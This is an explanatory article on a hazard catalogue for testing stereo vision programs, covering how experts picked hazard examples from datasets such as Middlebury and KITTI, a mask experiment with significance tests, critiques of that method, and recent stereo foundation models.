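| 16 | Light Sources | The program cannot locate the lamp that casts the shadows | Visualisation |
| 271 | Medium | Particles move fast enough to blur | Visualisation |
| 370 | Object | An object is more complex than expected | Visualisation |
| 537 | Objects | The program cannot determine how many objects there are | Visualisation |
| 724 | Objects | Objects are so transparent that the scene looks cluttered | Visualisation |
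| 997 | Observer - Optomechanics | The lens repeats the scene in miniature across the image | Visualisation |
| 1154 | Observer - Electronics | A higher resolution than expected brings more noise | Visualisation |
| 1350 | Algorithm | The program's models are incomplete | Visualisation |
| 125 | Light Sources | A lamp is too strong | Dataset frame |
| 445 | Object | An object has no texture | Dataset frame |
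| 481 | Object | An object is partly shiny and partly dull, with glare | Dataset frame |
| 584 | Objects | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | Dataset frame |
| 706 | Objects | A mirror is so close that the program takes the reflected scene for real | Dataset frame |
| 1059 | Observer - Optomechanics | A ghost image of the aperture appears | Dataset frame |
| 1123 | Observer - Electronics | The exposure is too short | Dataset frame |

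HID 1350 is hard to illustrate because the fault is in the program, so a picture can only show a scene that the program would misread. The dataset frames are more useful to a tester because each comes with a second view from the other camera and ground truth for at least part of the image.

### How the experts searched for examples

For the 2015 paper, the group searched the 2006 and 2014 Middlebury datasets of indoor scenes and the KITTI dataset of road scenes. It divided the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision evenly among the experts. Each expert looked for the assigned entries in every dataset and outlined at least one example of each hazard found, since marking every occurrence would have taken too long. The annotation software showed the images in random order so that the experts would not favour those at the start of a dataset.

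Each expert had to decide how large and how severe an example should be. For *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, the second study, the group wrote down a procedure:

1. Look through the dataset, noting what recurs and which images look difficult, such as those with visible lamps, glare, mirror-like reflections or large occlusions.
2. For each entry, look for an image that meets the whole description.
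3. Check that the affected area is large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image, and that it has valid ground truth.
4. If several images qualify, prefer one that shows no other hazard.
5. Otherwise, take the image with the strongest effect over the largest area.

1/64 of a 640 by 480 pixel image is 4,800 pixels, or a patch of 80 by 60. A much smaller patch would hardly change the error for the whole image, however badly the program did there.

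Choosing frames that show a single hazard makes failures easier to explain, but the experts could not always do so. The lists that Zendel and colleagues published name only 71 different frames for 76 examples, because five frames each illustrate two hazards. One frame from Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, illustrates both HID 305 (an object moves too fast) and HID 904 (the camera moves too fast). If a program fails on this frame, a tester cannot tell which hazard caused the failure.

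### How many hazards had an example

The 2017 journal paper gives these results for the first search. The last column is calculated from them:

| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Outlined areas | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 55 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 80 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 101 | 76 | 26% |

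There are more outlines than hazards because some hazards affect several separate areas. The group was not surprised that KITTI came first. It is the largest of the three datasets, and its makers had the least control over the scenes, so it includes motion blur and windscreen reflections. Relative to its size, though, Middlebury 2014 has far more variety, with about 2.5 hazards per image pair compared with 0.4 for KITTI.

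The group does not report how many different hazards it found across the three datasets. The three counts add up to 167, so at least 122 of the 289 entries had no example in any dataset, and more if some hazards appear in more than one. The datasets often lacked examples of effects of the medium, of the sensor, and of several light sources acting together.

The second study covered five collections: all the Middlebury datasets, both versions of KITTI, Sintel, a set of difficult road scenes from Heidelberg called HCI, and Freiburg, a set of computer-generated scenes. At least two people examined each collection. Of the 117 entries on the stereo list, 48 had an acceptable example in at least one collection, and 50 had none.

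That leaves 19 entries. They are probably the ones for which the experts found candidates but then rejected them, because the ground truth was missing, the area was too small or the experts disagreed. The published lists fit this explanation. They include 65 rejected frames, and exactly 19 entries have rejected frames but no accepted one, not counting HIDs 6 and 259, which the group reported as missing. (The lists of accepted frames contain 47 different HIDs, one fewer than the paper reports.)

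| Collection | Accepted examples | Rejected examples |
|---|---|---|
| HCI | 16 | 30 |
| Freiburg | 16 | 7 |
| Sintel | 16 | 5 |
| KITTI | 14 | 12 |
| Middlebury | 14 | 11 |

KITTI had the most hazards in the first study but tied for the fewest in the second, even though the second study included more KITTI images. The second study used a shorter hazard list and stricter rules. The group had illustrated HIDs 1059 and 1123 with dataset frames in 2015, but in 2017 all the frames for these two entries were rejected.

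The accepted examples are also spread unevenly across the locations. Light Sources and Object each have 12 entries with an accepted frame, Objects has 11, Optomechanics nine and Medium three. None of the stereo list's nine entries on the camera's electronics has an accepted frame, probably because people who publish a dataset discard recordings from a faulty camera. Testers need those recordings to find out whether a program can detect such a fault.

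### Planning an image that is missing

A catalogue entry can serve as an informal specification for a new image. HID 310, one of the 32 missing hazards that the group printed as suggestions, describes two similar objects of different sizes that look equally large and lie on the same epipolar line. For example, with a focal length of 700 pixels, a bottle 20 centimetres high at 2 metres and one 30 centimetres high at 3 metres both appear 70 pixels high. If the middle of each bottle is level with the cameras, the bottles occupy the same rows of pixels. With the cameras half a metre apart, the correct disparities are 175 and 117 pixels, and a program that mistakes each bottle for the other will get both wrong.

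The tester still has to choose the bottles, the distances and the background, because the entry specifies none of them.

Testers can make some of the missing images without setting up a new scene. For HID 1094, where one camera is slightly out of focus, they can blur one image of an existing pair by computer. The ground truth remains valid because the scene has not changed. The same approach works for HID 1261, where one camera delivers a negative.

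HID 695, a large concave mirror that shows part of the scene upside down, is much harder. Laser scanners and projected patterns are unreliable on mirrors, so the tester needs another way to measure the surface. The tester must also decide whether the correct distance is to the glass or to the reflected image, and for a robot that must not hit the mirror, it is the distance to the glass.

### The mask experiment

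Finding an example of a hazard does not prove that the hazard troubles a program. To test this, the group ran six stereo programs on the three datasets from its first search and compared their errors in four kinds of area, which it called masks:

- Outline: the area that an expert had marked as showing the hazard.
- Box: a rectangle at the same place as the outline.
- Random boxes: 100 rectangles of that size for each outline, at random positions in the same image.
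- Whole image: everything except a strip at the left border, where the right camera cannot see the same points.

The random boxes are the most important control. A small area often contains few pixels with ground truth, so its error rate can be extreme by chance. If small areas alone caused the high errors, the random boxes would have high errors too. The box around the hazard was included to test whether a tester needs to draw an exact outline.

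The group counted a pixel as wrong if the program's disparity was more than 2 pixels off or if the program gave no answer. The error rate for an area is

e = wrong pixels with ground truth / all pixels with ground truth.

The limit of 2 pixels is generous for distant objects, since in the earlier stereo example an error of that size meant that a distance of 50 metres was measured as 70. The group chose it to check whether a program had found roughly the right match, and small measurement errors did not matter for that.

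The next table gives the error rate inside the outlines divided by the rate for whole images. The last column shows the result of a significance test for the same comparison.

| Program | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD block matching (1998) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Semi-global matching (2008) | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 4.89 |
| Census block matching (2010) | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 5.95 |
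| Cost-volume filtering (2011) | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.19 |
| PatchMatch (2011) | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation (2014) | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| All six together | | | | 9.64 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and they average 1.6. If a program gets 20% of all pixels wrong, a ratio of 1.6 means it gets 32% wrong inside the outlines. Zendel and colleagues had published nearly the same ratios in 2015, but without a significance test. The largest change between the two versions was for SAD on Middlebury 2006, from 1.61 to 1.47.

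The test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two areas within each image. It takes the difference between their error rates, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks, counting a rank as negative if the difference goes the other way. With W for this sum and N for the number of images where the two rates differ,

z = W / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6).

Suppose there are ten images and the outline has the higher error rate in all of them. Then W is 55 and z is about 2.8. If the three smallest differences went the other way, W would be 43 and z about 2.2. A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level (a p-value below 0.05).

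These are the values for all six programs together, arranged so that a positive value means the area named first was harder:

| Comparison | z |
|---|---|
| Outline and whole image | 9.64 |
| Box and whole image | 9.43 |
| Outline and random boxes | 8.53 |
| Box and random boxes | 8.23 |
| Outline and box | 4.89 |
| Random boxes and whole image | −1.10 |

The outlined areas were harder than random boxes of similar size in the same images, so neither their small size nor a few generally difficult images can explain the result. They were also harder than the hazards' bounding boxes, which include some of the surroundings. But the difference was small enough for the group to recommend bounding boxes as a substitute that takes less work.

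The overall value of 9.64 overstates the certainty because it is calculated as if the results of six programs on the same image were independent. A blank wall that makes one program fail will often make the others fail too. The six separate values average 3.8, which is still clearly significant.

The z value of 0.87 for cross-scale cost aggregation, the newest of the six programs, is not significant, even though the program had the highest ratio of all on Middlebury 2014. The low z value is probably due to KITTI, which supplied 62 of the 98 images with outlines and on which the program's ratio was only 1.07.

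Zendel and colleagues observe that older and faster programs tended to have the highest z values. The treatment of missing answers may have contributed, because the experiment counts each one as an error. The group ran SAD, semi-global and census matching with a filter that discards results where there is too little texture, so these programs give no answer on a blank wall. The other three programs had a filter that smooths the results instead, and their z values are all lower. The group later warned against penalising programs for giving no answer where they cannot measure something, as this scoring does.

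### Comparing whole frames

In the second study, the group compared whole images instead of outlined areas. It ran a new set of programs on all five collections and sorted the images into five classes by the share of pixels whose disparity was more than 4 pixels off. The easiest class had under 5% wrong pixels and the hardest at least 50%. Zendel and colleagues count nine programs in the abstract but list eight in the paper itself, including MC-CNN, which used a neural network.

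For every program and every collection, the frames the experts chose as hazard examples fell into the difficult classes more often than the other frames did, and into the easy classes less often. The group reports this as a visible trend in its charts, without a significance test. MC-CNN's developers had trained the network on KITTI 2012, so its results on those images are little evidence of how well it handles new ones.

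The experiment also tested whether a few hazard frames are enough to compare programs. From Sintel's 1,064 frames, the group compared 13 hazard frames with 13 random frames and the 13 easiest ones. The hazard frames separated the programs about as well as the random frames did, so Zendel and colleagues call them a representative subset of the dataset. They can only be representative for comparing programs, because they are harder than average and every program would score worse on them than on the full dataset. Their advantage over random frames is that each comes with a possible reason for a failure.

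### Whether the catalogue deserves the credit

In both experiments, the experts picked out difficult areas and images, but it is less certain that the catalogue helped them. They knew how stereo programs work, so they could have recognised a blank wall or a mirror as difficult without it. In the second study, their instructions were to begin by noting images that looked difficult.

A better test would have included a second group of experts who marked difficult areas without the catalogue. If their areas had been just as hard for the programs, the catalogue would have added nothing to the experts' judgement for these images. It might still have helped them find a wider range of hazards, which neither experiment measured.

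The experts could also choose a striking example, and the rules for the second study called for the one with the strongest effect if no image showed just one hazard. The results therefore apply mainly to severe cases. A faint reflection also fits the description of some entries but may cause no errors.

Computer-generated scenes avoid some of these problems. *UnrealStereo* (2016) presented a tool that automatically marks hazardous regions, such as every pixel of a shiny surface. It builds on the AIT group's framework, and its stated aim was to remove manual marking. Automatic marking also prevents an expert from choosing only the areas that look worst, although somebody still has to decide which hazards to include.

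KITTI's laser scanner often fails on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces, which are also hazards for stereo programs. Only 45.7% of KITTI's pixels have ground truth, and inside the outlines only 37.0% do. In the two Middlebury datasets, 96% to 97% of all pixels have ground truth, as do more than 91% of those inside the outlines.

This gap could hide errors. If an expert outlines a car window, the scanner may have measured the frame but not the glass. The experiment then scores the program only on the frame, which is easy to match. KITTI's true ratios may well be higher than the published ones. The group acknowledges that the missing data greatly reduced KITTI's value for the experiment. For its second study, the group required ground truth at the hazard, which makes each result more reliable but excludes hazards that no scanner can measure.

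Most of the catalogue remains untested. The outlines cover at most 167 of the 947 entries, or 18%, and the group reports only averages over all the outlines. A few common hazards, such as missing texture, could have caused most of the extra errors while many others did no harm, so the average of 1.6 is no evidence about any single entry. Testing one entry properly would require many images of that hazard at different strengths, but the 236 outlines include only one or two examples of most of the hazards found.

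### How stereo programs cope now

The six programs in the mask experiment date from 1998 to 2014 and use hand-designed matching rules. Current programs learn to match from large collections of images, so the table's ratios should not be applied to them. According to *ExStereo* (2026), the field has moved towards stereo foundation models, which work on new kinds of scene without further training. FoundationStereo established this approach. These models also draw on programs that estimate depth from a single picture.

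This helps most where matching alone fails, such as on a blank wall. A program that has learned what rooms look like can infer that the wall is flat and continues between its corners. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) reports smoother depth in the textureless parts of Middlebury and ETH3D from a program that was not trained on either dataset and takes 66 milliseconds per image pair. The program also matches transparent and shiny surfaces better.

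Mirrors and glass are still difficult, and results on them vary widely between programs. *PromptStereo* (2026) gives reasonable results even on large mirrors, where FoundationStereo does poorly. *FAST* (2026) compared its program with FoundationStereo and another leading program, S²M², on Booster, a dataset with many transparent and reflective objects. In one scene, both other programs gave the depth of the background behind a transparent object. FAST made fewer errors inside the transparent area.

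This kind of error can be large. In the earlier stereo system, a glass door 2 metres from the cameras has a correct disparity of 175 pixels. A program that instead matches the wall behind it, 4 metres from the cameras, reports about 88 pixels, and a robot that relies on this result will drive into the door.

Researchers still name much the same difficulties as the catalogue. *Geometry Reinforced Efficient Attention Tuning Equipped with Normals for Robust Stereo Matching* (2026) lists hidden, textureless, repetitive, shiny and transparent regions among the main reasons programs trained on artificial images do worse on real ones. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) reports that even the best current methods can fail on strong reflections, transparent surfaces, severe changes in lighting and ambiguous shapes. A repeat of the mask experiment today would probably show a smaller gap for blank walls than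 for mirrors and glass, and measuring the gap would require ground truth from something other than a laser scanner.
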